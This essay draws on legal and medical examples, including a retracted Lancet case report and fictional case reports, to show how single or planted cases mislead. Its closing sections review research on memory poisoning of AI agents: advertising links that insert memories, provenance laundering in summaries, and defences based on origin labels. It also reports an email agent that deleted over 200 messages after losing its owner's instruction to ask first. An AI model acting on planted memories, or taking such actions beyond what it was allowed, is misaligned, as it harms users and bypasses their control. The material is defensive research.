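Schauer's legal examples can't show how often this happens, because he chose them himself, and he admits that they may be as unrepresentative as the cases he complains about. Rachlinski describes an experiment that comes closer to showing the mechanism. Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon asked people to decide whether a man was liable for posting allegedly defamatory material on an internet bulletin board. Part of the question was whether such a board is like a newspaper. People who read good things about the man's character were more inclined to find in his favour. They also changed their answer to the general question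 of whether a bulletin board is like a newspaper, even though his character had no bearing on it.

Sherwin thinks the ordinary habits of judges partly correct for the influence of a single case. A judge who is tempted to change a rule must first read the earlier decisions that applied it, and will usually find at least one in which it worked well. If no precedent applies, the judge looks for similar cases. In Sherwin's example, one person owns the land above a cave and another owns the entrance. Earlier courts have given minerals to whoever owns the land above, so a judge might do the same with the cave. She doesn't think the comparison proves anything, since a cave is not a mineral deposit, but she thinks looking for it is useful because it makes the judge consider more of the situations that the new rule will cover.

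Some experimental evidence suggests that a second case helps. In a study that Rachlinski cites, people set damages for an outrageous fraud, a serious injury caused by a dangerous product, or both. Among those who saw only one case, awards were higher for the fraud, but those who saw both awarded more for the injury, apparently because the comparison reminded them that physical harm is worse.

Nakayashiki's results suggest a limit to this remedy, at least for AI agents. The run log gave the models the equivalent of hundreds of earlier cases. This kept them from overreacting to a failure with no lesson attached, but it often failed to do so after they had read a lesson that drew the wrong conclusion. A log of totals is not much like a set of reasoned judgments. But if the same holds more widely, an agent should look at the other cases before it writes the lesson, because looking afterwards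 may be too late.

Rachlinski agrees with much of Schauer's criticism but doubts that legislatures do better. Court systems have ways to recover from a bad rule. Appeal judges are further from the emotion of the trial, and courts in other states consider the same question with different facts, so lawyers can compare the answers and abandon the poor ones. Courts also see a problem from both sides, as when a customer sues a business over a harsh contract in one case and the business sues to enforce it in another. The US Supreme Court has no court above it and no equal in the country, which may be why so many of Schauer's examples come from there. An agent whose sessions all read one playbook is in a similar position, since there is no other version to compare it with.

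Legislatures can also build a law around a single case. In the late 1970s chemical waste began leaking into homes at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built over an old dump. Congress responded with a law that let the government recover the cost of cleaning up a waste site from anyone who had dumped there and any past or present owner of the land. This suited Love Canal, which had many homes and one large company that could pay. It worked badly at sites where most of the polluters had gone bankrupt, because the few that remained had to pay for everyone. The law's strict cleanup standards also made sense for a residential street but wasted money on empty land.

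Rachlinski compares this to *overfitting* in statistics, where a model matches the quirks of its data so closely that it predicts new data poorly. He faults Congress for copying the details of one site, Love Canal, into a rule for all sites, but not for acting on the case, which may have drawn attention to a real problem. Similarly, a single failed export could be treated as a good reason to check Ellery but a poor basis for a rule about which tool to use.

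### How cases are selected

Even a judge with perfect judgment would have trouble generalizing from the cases that reach an appeal court, because they are not a random sample. Schauer and Zeckhauser trace how ordinary cases drop out before reaching appeal. Most events cause no dispute, and most disputes never become lawsuits. Many lawsuits settle, and many losing parties accept the verdict. Litigation is expensive, so those who continue usually have a special reason.

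Litigants sometimes choose which case to appeal in order to obtain a favourable rule. Schauer and Zeckhauser imagine a tobacco company facing suits from many smokers. It settles two dozen of them and accepts the trial court's verdict in a dozen more. It appeals only the case of a smoker who had received especially obvious warnings and went on smoking even after becoming ill. A lawyer for smokers would instead appeal on behalf of the most sympathetic client. Either way, the court bases a rule for everyone on an extreme case.

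This can mislead without anyone lying, as when Zanric's maker passes on true records of Ellery's failures and nothing else. In the odds calculation, the multiplier compares how likely a report would be if the tool had broken with how likely it would be if the tool were working. Ellery fails about one night in six even when nothing is wrong, so a competitor with access to the records could always find a failure to report. Both probabilities are therefore close to 100%, which makes the multiplier close to one, and the agent should be no more worried about Ellery than it was before.

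News coverage selects cases too. A jury once awarded damages to a McDonald's customer burned by the chain's very hot coffee, and the award was widely reported. Restaurant owners who heard about it probably didn't hear about similar suits that courts had dismissed, or about the billions of hot drinks that people finish safely every year. Schauer and Zeckhauser suspect that restaurants across America began serving cooler coffee, even where the owners knew the odds. Those owners still had to worry that customers who had heard of the award might be more inclined to sue.

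Selective settlement can also protect a bad rule. Schauer notes that once a court sets a clear rule, people on the wrong side of it expect to lose and tend to settle, so the court gets few chances to notice its mistake. Companies that face the same rule repeatedly may think it worth fighting, but he still expects courts to correct bad rules more slowly than they make them. When a case that could correct the rule does arrive, it is again a single case and may mislead the court in a new direction.

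*Hard Cases Make Bad Law?* (Shahshahani, 2021) uses a mathematical model to reach a more hopeful conclusion. In the model, a court wants to make a good general rule and to treat the parties fairly. It may bend the rule if the case involves a hardship that the law cannot take into account.

One of his real examples concerns Cindy Lee Garcia, an actress who took a small part in what she thought was an action film set in the Arabian desert. The filmmakers dubbed her lines with insults to the prophet Muhammad, and she received death threats. She asked a court to make YouTube remove the trailer, claiming copyright in her brief performance. Her claim was very weak under settled law, because a film would be almost impossible to distribute if everyone who appeared in it owned a share. A panel of appeal judges still ruled for her in 2014. A larger panel of the same court reversed the decision the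 next year.

Shahshahani then adds a lawyer who picks cases to move the law towards a rule she prefers. If her choice of cases is modest, the law turns out better on average than it would with random cases, even if her preferred rule is a bad one. Cases with distracting hardships could spoil the law for her too, so she tends to avoid them. If she can wait as long as she likes for the perfect case, the result depends on her aims, and extreme aims leave the law worse off than it would be without such a lawyer.

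Under the model's assumptions, the court knows which rule is best and later judges can't change the rule it makes. The model therefore shows that selection can sometimes help, but not how often. A tobacco company with dozens of suits to choose from and a tool maker with a competitor's full run log both seem closer to the powerful lawyer than to the modest one.

### When there are few cases to learn from

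Schauer advises courts to postpone broad rules until they have seen several cases, and some legal systems make a rule binding only after a set number of decisions agree. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), by James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, is about organisations that can't wait that long. An army may go decades without a major battle, and an airline hopes never to have a second fatal crash to compare with the first.

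March and his colleagues describe two ways to learn more from a single event. An organisation can study the event in greater detail and ask people with different roles and interests what they think happened. It can also consider events that almost happened or might have happened. A near-collision between two aircraft provides much of the information that a crash would, without the deaths. This approach helps correct outcome bias because it treats the actual outcome as only one of several that the same situation could have produced.

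People can argue that a near-collision shows the system is dangerous, or that it shows the safeguards work. The more closely they study a single event, the more explanations they will find, including wrong ones.

An agent with a failed export is usually better off than an army because it can easily get another case by sending Ellery a small test file. If the test succeeds, the tool hasn't broken for good. If it fails, the agent has the second failure that would justify switching, provided the two failures are independent. A test sent a minute later may reach the same overloaded server, so the agent should wait a while before sending the test.

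## Checking that a reported case is genuine

Sending Ellery a small test file shows whether the tool works now, but not what happened on the night of the failed export. That matters if the agent has only somebody else's report of that night. Such a report can mislead in three ways. The event may never have happened, it may have had a different cause from the one reported, or the report may be accurate but come from someone who arranged or chose the event to bring about a rule. A check that catches one of these problems can easily miss the others.

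### Opponents with something to lose

A common-law court mostly leaves the investigation of a case to the two sides. Each has a reason to look for faults in the other's story, because it stands to lose if the other wins. Suppose a customer sues Ellery's maker over the failed export. The customer has to produce evidence of the failure, such as the error message, and perhaps a witness who can explain where the message came from. The maker's lawyers can question that witness under oath and bring the maker's own server records. If the export never failed, the records will probably show that. If it failed because the customer sent a damaged file, the maker has every reason to find that out too.

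But it tests only what the parties dispute. When both sides agree on a fact, the court normally accepts it, which saves time but can let a false claim go unchecked if the parties are dishonest. In 1796 the US Supreme Court heard a challenge to a federal tax on carriages. To make the sum large enough for an appeal, the government and the taxpayer, Daniel Hylton, agreed that he kept 125 carriages for his own private use. This was almost certainly untrue, but neither side wanted to disprove it. The Court upheld the tax in one of its first decisions on whether an Act of Congress was constitutional.

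Federal courts now refuse to decide a dispute once they learn that the parties staged it. In *United States v. Johnson* (1943), a tenant sued his landlord for charging more than the wartime rent limit. The landlord replied that the rent control law was unconstitutional, and the district court agreed. But the tenant had sued at the landlord's request and under a false name. He had never met the lawyer who appeared for him or read the complaint, and he learned from a local newspaper how much money he was supposed to be demanding. The Supreme Court threw out the judgment without deciding whether rent control was constitutional.

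The federal government exposed the arrangement. It wanted to keep the law, and it had a right to join the case because the validity of an Act of Congress was at stake. It then obtained a sworn statement from the tenant, which the landlord didn't contradict. If no outsider had been watching, the ruling might well have stood, since a judge who sees two lawyers on opposite sides has little reason to ask who found them. Other tenants had the most to lose, but they had no part in the case.

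The rule against staged disputes tests the parties' motives rather than the facts they allege. The Court only had to decide whether the two sides wanted different results, and it could do that without finding anything in the complaint false. The tenant may really have paid too much rent. The rule is too narrow to stop a tobacco company from appealing only its most favourable case, because the opponent in that case is real and wants to win.

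### Precedents that don't exist

Courts also rely on reports of earlier cases, and the first check is simple because anyone with access to a legal database can look a case up. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, which the Georgia Court of Appeals decided in June 2025, a woman had asked a trial court to reopen her divorce. The judge refused in an order that relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order for the judge to sign, a common practice in American courts.

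The wife pointed out the invented cases when she appealed. The husband's lawyer responded with a brief that cited 11 more cases that were either invented or irrelevant, including one to support a request for legal fees. The appeal judges cancelled the order, sent the matter back to the trial court and fined the lawyer $2,500. They suspected that generative AI had produced the citations. Courts rely on opponents with something to lose to catch such problems, and the wife did, but only after a judge had missed them. If she hadn't been able to afford an appeal, the order would have remained in place.

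Medical journals have the same trouble. Maxim Topaz and colleagues, in a 2026 letter to *The Lancet*, reported an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one in 277 of those published in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. Software can find many of these false citations by searching for each title. Citations to real sources that don't support the claim are harder to find, because somebody has to read the source.

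### A death attributed to breast milk

A medical case report has no opposing party to attack it. In 2005 a 13-day-old Canadian boy died with a high level of morphine in his blood. His mother had been taking Tylenol with codeine, a common painkiller after childbirth. The body turns some codeine into morphine, and a genetic test indicated that she was one of a minority of people whose bodies do this unusually fast. The coroner's office asked Gideon Koren, a prominent paediatrician and toxicologist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids), to examine the file.

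Koren, Cairns and colleagues gave their explanation in *Pharmacogenetics of morphine poisoning in a breastfed neonate of a codeine-prescribed mother*, which appeared in *The Lancet* in 2006. They concluded that the mother's body had made so much morphine from the codeine that her milk had poisoned her son.

The one-page report changed medical practice in many countries. The American Academy of Pediatrics had listed codeine as generally compatible with breastfeeding. In August 2007 the US Food and Drug Administration warned of a possible danger to infants, and Health Canada did the same in October 2008, according to Medical Xpress (2015). European regulators followed. Doctors increasingly prescribed new mothers stronger, more addictive opioids instead, such as oxycodone and hydromorphone.

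Nobody disputes that the baby died with morphine in his blood, but Zipursky and Juurlink (2020), in *The Implausibility of Neonatal Opioid Toxicity from Breastfeeding*, dispute that breast milk was the cause. Their argument is mostly a comparison of doses. Milk frozen three days before the death contained 87 nanograms of morphine per millilitre. At a litre a day, about twice what a baby of his size would normally drink, he would have swallowed 87 micrograms of morphine daily. The suggested dose for treating a baby of about that weight is up to 3,200 micrograms a day.

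The mother's genes explain only a small part of this gap. In a study of 26 people who each took one dose of codeine, those who convert it to morphine quickly had about 45% more total exposure to morphine than those who convert it at the normal rate. The baby's blood contained 70 micrograms of morphine per litre, while earlier researchers had found at most 2.2 in breastfed newborns whose mothers took regular doses of codeine.

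Small doses could still build up in a baby who couldn't get rid of the drug. Another research team had simulated this with every assumption set to its extreme, including a baby who cleared no morphine, and reached 54 micrograms per litre after two weeks. That is still below 70, but the simulation used too low a dose for the mother because the original report had understated it. The correct dose would have given a higher figure. The assumption that the baby cleared no morphine is harder to defend, because babies clear it through the kidneys and this baby's paediatrician had noted five wet nappies on the day before he died.

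The strongest evidence is the level of codeine in the baby's blood, which the original toxicology report gave as 300 micrograms per litre, roughly 50 times the peak in other newborns whose mothers took codeine while breastfeeding. A mother who converts codeine to morphine quickly should, if anything, pass on slightly less codeine. Zipursky and Juurlink infer that the baby took in codeine and that his own body turned it into morphine. His blood also contained about as much acetaminophen, the other painkiller in the tablets, as expected soon after an ordinary dose, and milk could have supplied only a small fraction of that.

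The morphine level seemed to fit the explanation based on the mother's genes, at least to readers who didn't work out the dose. The *Lancet* report left out the codeine level, which contradicted that explanation. Readers could have checked every published figure against the laboratory record and still not have seen the best evidence against the report's conclusion.

### The defence and the retraction

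Nicholas Bateman, a toxicologist in Edinburgh, and colleagues wrote to *The Lancet* in 2007 to question whether milk could deliver a fatal dose. When the letter appeared in August 2008, Koren's team replied that the mother's fast metabolism explained the morphine. They attributed the acetaminophen to drugs moving around the body after death, which can distort blood tests. Zipursky and Juurlink answer that acetaminophen moves very little after death, particularly within the first day, when this sample was taken.

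Koren had also tried to stop the letter by suggesting that Bateman was working for the painkiller's manufacturer, according to Ben Taub's *New Yorker* investigation, *Did a Celebrated Researcher Obscure a Baby's Poisoning?* (2026). Another subsidiary of the manufacturer's parent company had named Bateman on an educational grant to his university. Juurlink declares in the review that he has accepted payment for legal opinions on painkillers. Readers might reasonably want to know both facts, but neither changes the amount of morphine in a litre of milk.

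An official review in 2015 found that hair tests from Motherisk, the drug-testing laboratory Koren founded, were inadequate and unreliable, and he gave up his Ontario medical licence in 2019. These facts are a good reason to re-examine his other work, but they are not evidence about how this baby died.

In 2020 Juurlink and others asked *The Lancet* to retract the report. They also challenged articles about the same death in two Canadian journals. Those journals consulted two outside experts and retracted the articles because the findings were unreliable. *The Lancet* referred the matter to SickKids, which treated it as a scientific disagreement. Juurlink told Retraction Watch, in *Lancet flags long-scrutinized report of infant poisoned by opioids in breast milk* (2026), that the hospital had simply asked Koren and three co-authors whether they stood by their findings. By Taub's account,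 the reviewers had considered only whether the authors had been so careless that the journal had to retract. The experts and the hospital reached different results partly because they addressed different questions.

Taub's article appeared in January 2026. While he was working on it, Parvaz Madadi, a former doctoral student of Koren's, went back through her old emails. In *20 years later, reflections on the retracted Lancet case report*, Madadi (2026) recalls defending the paper as a student. She now wrote to *The Lancet* alleging that Koren had falsified toxicological data. The journal attached an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers, on 3 February and asked SickKids to investigate again.

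In November the journal retracted the report, after the second inquiry had found that the authors left out the codeine and acetaminophen levels in the baby's blood and the codeine in his stomach, and that this amounted to falsification. *The fallout of a Lancet study retracted* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the baby's mother still has the paper as Koren first submitted it. She says that it included the supposedly missing data and that the data don't change the result. Taub saw a twelve-page draft that contained both blood levels. *The Lancet* confirmed that an editor had asked for a shorter version, but replied that authors remain responsible for completeness when they shorten a paper.

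The draft makes it harder to believe that Koren set out to hide the figures from the journal. It doesn't explain why he removed these particular figures, when they would have taken up only one line. It also means the editors had once seen the codeine level and didn't recognize its importance.

We therefore know that the baby died with codeine and morphine in his blood, and that the published report omitted important evidence. Pharmacologically, breast milk is a very poor explanation for those levels, although the mother still accepts it. How the codeine reached him remains unsettled. Taub's investigation suggested that someone gave him the medicine directly, but blood levels can't show who did so or whether it was a mistake. The retraction doesn't settle the cause either, because SickKids ruled only on whether the authors had reported the case honestly.

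The retraction also left open what nursing mothers should do, and the advice against codeine may be defensible even if the case behind it is unreliable. In July 2026, the Breastfeeding Network's *Codeine and Breastfeeding* noted that Britain's medicines regulator and National Health Service still recommended against codeine. Several specialist references allow it with caution. The charity said it couldn't support routine use until the regulator had reviewed the evidence, particularly since better painkillers were available. Zipursky and Juurlink don't recommend codeine as a first choice either, because its effect varies so much between people.

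### The patient who never existed

Juurlink had once taught the *Lancet* case to medical students. After Bateman persuaded him the numbers were wrong, he searched for reports of other babies poisoned in this way. Most reports were vague, and many relied on parents' memories. He found only one that seemed convincing, a 2010 article called "Baby boy blue" by Michael Rieder and Koren in *Paediatrics & Child Health*, the journal of the Canadian Paediatric Society.

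The article described a week-old boy who was feeding poorly and breathing slowly while his mother took codeine. It reported a potentially toxic level of morphine in his blood and said he improved after doctors gave him a drug that reverses opioids. It also mentioned a sister born in Sri Lanka and a brother born by caesarean. Years later, Juurlink shared a taxi with Rieder during a conference and asked about the case. "Oh, we made it up," Rieder told him. He later explained that they had written it as a cautionary tale for teaching.

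Careful reading would not have shown that the patient was invented. Two experts had chosen symptoms that fitted an opioid overdose. The morphine level was surprisingly high, but doctors publish case reports because something surprised them. To find out, someone had to ask for the medical record or, as Juurlink did, ask an author. Invented patients in clinical trials are similarly hard to detect, and they can do more damage because guidelines depend on trials.

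In February 2026, after Taub published Rieder's admission, the journal issued corrections to 138 articles published over 25 years, stating that the patients in them were fictional. The articles belonged to a series that used a short case to introduce findings from a national surveillance programme. *Journal admits case reports published for 25 years are fiction* (Medical Brief, 2026) reports that the editor-in-chief, Joan Robinson, said the journal had chosen fictional cases to protect patients' privacy. None of the articles had told readers that the cases were fictional. The journal's instructions to authors did mention fictional cases by 2015, but a doctor who looked up an article would have had no reason to read those instructions.

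Robinson also argued that nearly all the cases illustrated well-known conditions, such as congenital syphilis, for which nobody would cite a single patient as evidence. That is a fair point about most of the series, but "Baby boy blue" supported a disputed claim that one of its authors had made and that had hardly any other evidence behind it.

The citation counts don't show how much harm the series did. A search of one database found that other publications had cited 61 of the 138 articles a total of 218 times. The Investigative Journalism Bureau, in *'Deeply troubling'* (2026), counted at least 117 citations in peer-reviewed publications, which other papers had cited at least 2,194 times. The Bureau describes more than 2,000 studies as affected, which is probably an overstatement. Many authors will have cited one of these articles for its real survey data, and a paper two steps away may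 have nothing to do with the fictional patient. But "Baby boy blue" did have some influence, since according to Taub at least one court case and a doctoral thesis cited it.

Juurlink wants the journal to retract "Baby boy blue", since the correction leaves its medical argument in place. The corrections also mislabelled a real case, because the journal labelled the whole series as fiction without checking each article. Farah Abdulsatar, a paediatrician in London, Ontario, had based one of the 138 articles on a real patient, whose case she had already published elsewhere and properly cited. When she complained, the editor accepted that the journal was at fault but told her that it would be difficult to correct the correction.

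## Planted cases in an agent's memory and labels of origin

Juurlink could ask an author about "Baby boy blue" because the article carried its authors' names. An agent's notes often don't name their source. Suppose an agent reads a forum post claiming that Ellery damages large files, and writes in its playbook that Ellery is unreliable for large exports. Weeks later, a new session reads this note among the lessons from the agent's own runs. The note doesn't show that the claim came from a stranger, who may have been an honest customer or may have worked for Zanric's maker.

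Security researchers use the term *memory poisoning* for putting false information or unwanted instructions into an agent's memory to influence what it does later. An attacker can do this without access to the memory, by planting the material in a web page, email or shared file that the agent reads as part of its work. The agent then saves the material in a note itself. By the time it acts on the note, it may no longer have the original document.

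Companies have already tried to plant memories in AI assistants as advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different attempts by 31 companies. The links, often behind a button that offered to summarise an article, opened the reader's own assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company favourably. All 31 were real businesses, including some in health and finance and one that sold security products.

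Microsoft gives no figure for how many of these attempts succeeded. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft's researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. The requests were cruder than a planted case because they asked for trust without a story to justify it. An invented report of a failed export could reach an agent's memory in much the same way.

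### How summaries lose the source

Many agents store short summaries of what they read instead of the full text. A summary keeps the claim that seems useful but tends to drop who made it and how sure they were. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls it *laundering* when an outside claim comes to look like part of the user's own history as a result.

Researchers had six fairly small, older language models write memories from tasks such as banking and travel booking. Between 96% and 100% of the memories presented outside material as the user's history, an established way of working or something the user had confirmed. With one model, 99% of the memories did this, but only 8% of the attacks led to a harmful action in the next task. A developer who counted only harmful actions would think that model's memory was fairly safe. The researchers asked for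 helpful memories but didn't ask the models to track sources, so the rates may be lower in systems that ask for this.

Newer models also lose track of where a claim came from. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, for example that the user lives in Seattle, but in one the user made the claim and in the other it came from a source that couldn't speak for the user. The study combined seven models with seven sets of memory-writing instructions, mostly adapted from existing products. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model stored at least some outside claims as if they had the user's authority. The other combination avoided the mistake only because it saved none of the outside claims.

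On average, the models dropped 74.0% of the outside claims, gave 17.8% too much authority, and kept only 8.2% with the source intact. More than two thirds of the claims they kept had therefore lost their source. When the researchers marked the claims to make sure the models kept them, the share with too much authority rose to 55.8%. An instruction to preserve the speaker and any uncertainty cut this share to 9.9%, and the models still kept almost as many claims.

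Summaries can also remove doubt. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave two memory products a casual remark that a colleague now had wider access rights. Both products rewrote it as a plain fact in all ten trials, whereas a simple store that kept the original words never did. Kwon then gave five models the false claim in different wordings and asked them to decide on access requests. When the claim was a flat statement, every model wrongly granted 81% of the requests. When it included the word "probably", three of them granted between 24% and 40%, and the other two granted none. Adding that the flat statement came from a user clearly changed only one model's decisions.

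Kwon therefore recommends that memory systems keep the original hedges. This would help with honest rumours and outdated facts, but an attacker can leave out the hedge.

### False permissions without an attacker

An agent can also mislead itself through changes it makes to its own memory. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) cites an email agent that, in February 2026, compressed its record of a conversation and lost its owner's instruction to ask before acting. The agent then deleted more than 200 messages that the owner had only wanted it to review.

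Their own experiment tested how well agents remember changing permissions. In one example, a manager lets an employee buy lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, and later limits this to lunches. An accounting record then lists the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments. The record doesn't authorize any purchases, but the model that maintains the memory adds refreshments to what the employee may order. When the employee asks for $6,000 of refreshments, a second model reads the memory and places the order.

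The second model is following the information it has. When the memory contained a false permission, the models that acted on it carried out the forbidden request 99.0% of the time. When the researchers replaced only the memory with a correct one, they did so once in 390 trials. A more careful acting model would probably not have helped much, because the false permission looked like a real one.

Most of these errors built up as the model revised its memory step by step, without rereading the earlier messages. When it kept structured records in this way, agents carried out 27.7% of the forbidden requests on average. The rate was 0.8% when the model read the whole history at once, and 4.3% when it rebuilt the memory from the full history every third step. Rebuilding used up to three times as much input text, and errors could return with the next few updates.

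The agent's own log also led to unsupported permission records. Cerruti and colleagues added a line to the history after each decision, and the memory model read it. Over three rounds, the model created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own log lines, compared with four when the added lines had no content. It treated a record of what the agent did as evidence of what the agent was allowed to do. But forbidden actions rose by less than three percentage points, and the larger effect was that agents carried out fewer legitimate requests.

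### Labels of origin

A *label of origin* is a separate field, stored with a memory, that records where the memory came from. Ordinary software can fill it in based on the channel the text arrived through, such as the user's keyboard or a web page. The label then stays the same even if the model rewords the memory many times.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes a strict form of origin labeling. Anything the agent writes from outside text keeps the outside label, and so does the output of a trusted tool that received such text. The agent can mention this material in an answer but can't base a payment, settings change or data transfer on it unless the user approves that particular action or at least two independent trusted sources support it. Ten copies of the same web page don't count as independent sources, much as repeated reports from one doubtful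 source soon stop adding evidence.

In Louck's tests with eight models, no attack succeeded against this design. Attacks that disguised a memory's origin succeeded 68% of the time against a defence that scored the text for trustworthiness, which was no better than having no defence. They succeeded 47% of the time against one that traced how each memory had developed from earlier ones.

It is hard to do much better by reading the text more suspiciously, because a planted memory and a legitimate one may look the same. Louck had a language model score memories for signs of malice and tried different thresholds for blocking them. The strictest threshold blocked every attack but also every legitimate action. The strictest threshold that allowed all the legitimate actions let through 26% of the attacks.

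A system can show the labels to the model and let it choose the action, or it can *enforce* them with software that blocks certain actions regardless of the model's choice. Studies differ on how much showing the labels helps. Xu and colleagues added notes about the source to the text of the memories, and in two tests with small models, 97% and 100% of attacks still succeeded. When software checked its own record of the source before each action, no attacks succeeded.

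Zhan and colleagues had more success with newer models. Without labels, the models acted on 50.3% of the claims that they should not have used. Naming the source in a sentence lowered this to 40.5%, a separate label lowered it to 5.8%, and using both lowered it to 2.7%. The models completed slightly more of the legitimate requests with labels than without, so they weren't simply refusing more often. In a test of the whole process, from writing the memory to acting on it, another model worked out the labels. Forbidden actions fell from 16.9% to zero, and the success rate on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%.

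The content of the label may matter too. Kwon tried marking memories as unverified, which reduced wrong decisions on access, but with one of the memory products the models still wrongly granted between 28% and 52% of requests. Telling the models outright to distrust their memory stopped the mistakes, but only because they passed every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. When Kwon gave three of the models a reliable staff directory to check, they made every decision correctly.

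### Six models with the same planted items

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) compared shown and enforced labels on the same tasks. Six current models each worked as an office assistant through 60 simulated sessions, paying invoices and sending reports. They had to remember details such as the bank accounts and billing contacts of twenty invented companies. The user supplied some of these details, and others arrived in outside documents, as they might when a real supplier changes banks.

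Motwani also planted 30 items in the documents. Some contradicted the user, some supplied a detail the user had never given, and some contained a request for an extra action. The workload had five versions, so each model faced 150 planted items.

In one set of runs, the memories had no labels. In another, the model saw whether each memory was trusted but could ignore the label. With enforced labels, software also stopped the agent from acting on an untrusted memory unless the user confirmed it. The table gives the share of planted items that later caused a wrong action and the share of requests each model completed correctly without involving the user. Motwani measured the second share in separate runs without planted items.

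| Model | Wrong actions: no labels | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Completed without the user: no labels | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
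| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Without labels, the models differed mainly in what they saved. Llama saved every planted item, while Claude Haiku 5.5 saved about 6% of them. But Haiku also saved only three of the eight genuine bank accounts that arrived in outside documents, and GPT-6 Luna saved none of the eight.

Showing the labels was almost enough to protect four models. When they had no trusted memory to use, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini and Haiku never acted on an untrusted one in 566 opportunities, whereas Llama did so in 347 of 349. But whenever any of the six models, including Llama, could see both kinds of memory and used one, it chose the trusted one. Labels mostly failed when the model had no trusted information to use instead, for example because the user had never mentioned the detail.

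With enforcement, planted items succeeded only against Llama, and only when the simulated user approved them. Motwani had set this user to approve a planted value one time in ten. No planted item succeeded when the user approved none, and the success rate against Llama rose to 15% when the user approved half. Enforcement added almost no protection for the models that already respected labels. But a developer may not know in advance how a model treats labels, and an update could change that.

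### What the labels cost

Enforcement reduced the share of requests completed without the user to 86% for every model, a drop of 3 to 14 percentage points. The figure was the same for every model because Motwani built the tasks so that, of the 105 requests in each run without planted items, 15 were the first to depend on a particular genuine detail from outside. Each of these required one exchange with the user, and the system then stored the answer as the user's own statement. An agent would therefore ask only once about a supplier's new bank account, however many invoices it paid afterwards. An agent that relied on more outside facts would have to ask more often.

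Showing labels hurt the performance of the careful models more than enforcing them did. With shown labels, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku completed only 70% to 75% of requests without the user because they kept asking for information they had already received. The system regularly merged memories about the same subject and gave the result the lowest level of trust. After the user confirmed a bank account, the next merge could combine that answer with the supplier's email and mark both as untrusted. The enforced version kept trusted and untrusted memories apart.

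Crude rules about sources can reduce an agent's usefulness much more than this. Cerruti and colleagues tried deleting any permission that cited a source without the authority to grant it. Forbidden actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but the share of legitimate requests that agents carried out fell from 93.1% to 53.2%. The filter removed valid permissions because they also cited a colleague. It also missed false permissions that cited the right manager but misstated what the manager had allowed.

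Labels are only as reliable as the system that assigns them. When Xu and colleagues removed a fifth of the source records in one test, their defence still blocked every forbidden action, but only 81% of legitimate actions succeeded. About 9% of the attacks succeeded when they instead forged 10% of the user confirmations.

Motwani's results probably understate what a determined attacker could do. The planted items were simple and didn't change in response to the defence, and defences that stopped nearly every fixed attack have often failed against attackers who adapted. The tasks were artificial, and each model ran with only one wording of the instructions. The simulated user always knew the right answer, whereas a real user might look for it in the email that contained the planted value.

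### Asking the user to confirm

Enforced labels leave the hardest decisions to a person, who may not give them much attention. Motwani cites field studies of browser security warnings in which the share of people who clicked through varied widely and was sometimes high. Frequent prompts may make people pay even less attention. Llama triggered about ten confirmation prompts per 100 requests, even without an attack. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku triggered none, because their users got an open question instead. A confirmation prompt is quicker to answer than an open question, but it shows the user a value that may be false and encourages them to approve it.

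In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) try to make these decisions easier to get right. The main agent can't read an untrusted memory until the user or a separate model approves it. The approval prompt shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. A computer-checked proof shows that no outside value can reach a sensitive action without approval, provided the labels and the display are accurate.

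The proof doesn't cover whether the user was right to approve. The system calls a value "trusted" if the user typed or confirmed it, but the value may still be false. After approval, the agent can use the same value with the same tool again without asking, so one careless approval can have a lasting effect.

Jiang and colleagues let users share their approvals so that they see fewer prompts. Once enough different users have approved an item, others can use it without checking. An attacker with many accounts might try to get a planted item approved, so each account counts only once, and an objection can halt the process until other users have reviewed the item. In tests with communities of up to 90 agents, no directly planted item gained this shared approval.

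### The cost of other defences

Labels need very little computing. Louck's check took about 1.3 millionths of a second per decision, while a language model took roughly two seconds to judge the text.

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the drawbacks of four simple defences in ordinary conversations with no attacker. The agent stored memories from five long conversations and answered 255 questions about them, and Bhowmik ran each test three times. The table shows how much extra text each defence gave the agent's model to process.

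| Defence | Extra text processed | What it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for suspicious phrases | 0% | Nothing |
| Check of origin | 0% | Nothing |
| Model that screens each message before storage | 1.5% | 0.4% of messages |
| Model that judges each memory on retrieval | 3.0% | 2.2% of retrieved memories |
| All four together | 4.5% | 0.4% of messages and 1.3% of retrieved memories |

The result for the origin check means little, because the conversations didn't record where messages came from. The check treated every message as the user's, so it could never block one.

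No defence measurably reduced the accuracy of the answers, although the test could easily have missed a loss of one or two percentage points. Some mistakes also didn't show up in the accuracy figures. The model that judged memories on retrieval withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of the questions. A reviewer looked at 50 of the withheld memories and found only two that contained anything to justify withholding them. Another 26 were relevant to the question, but withholding them turned a correct answer into a wrong one only three times. The same mistakes might matter more in a task with less information to spare.

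### True records that mislead

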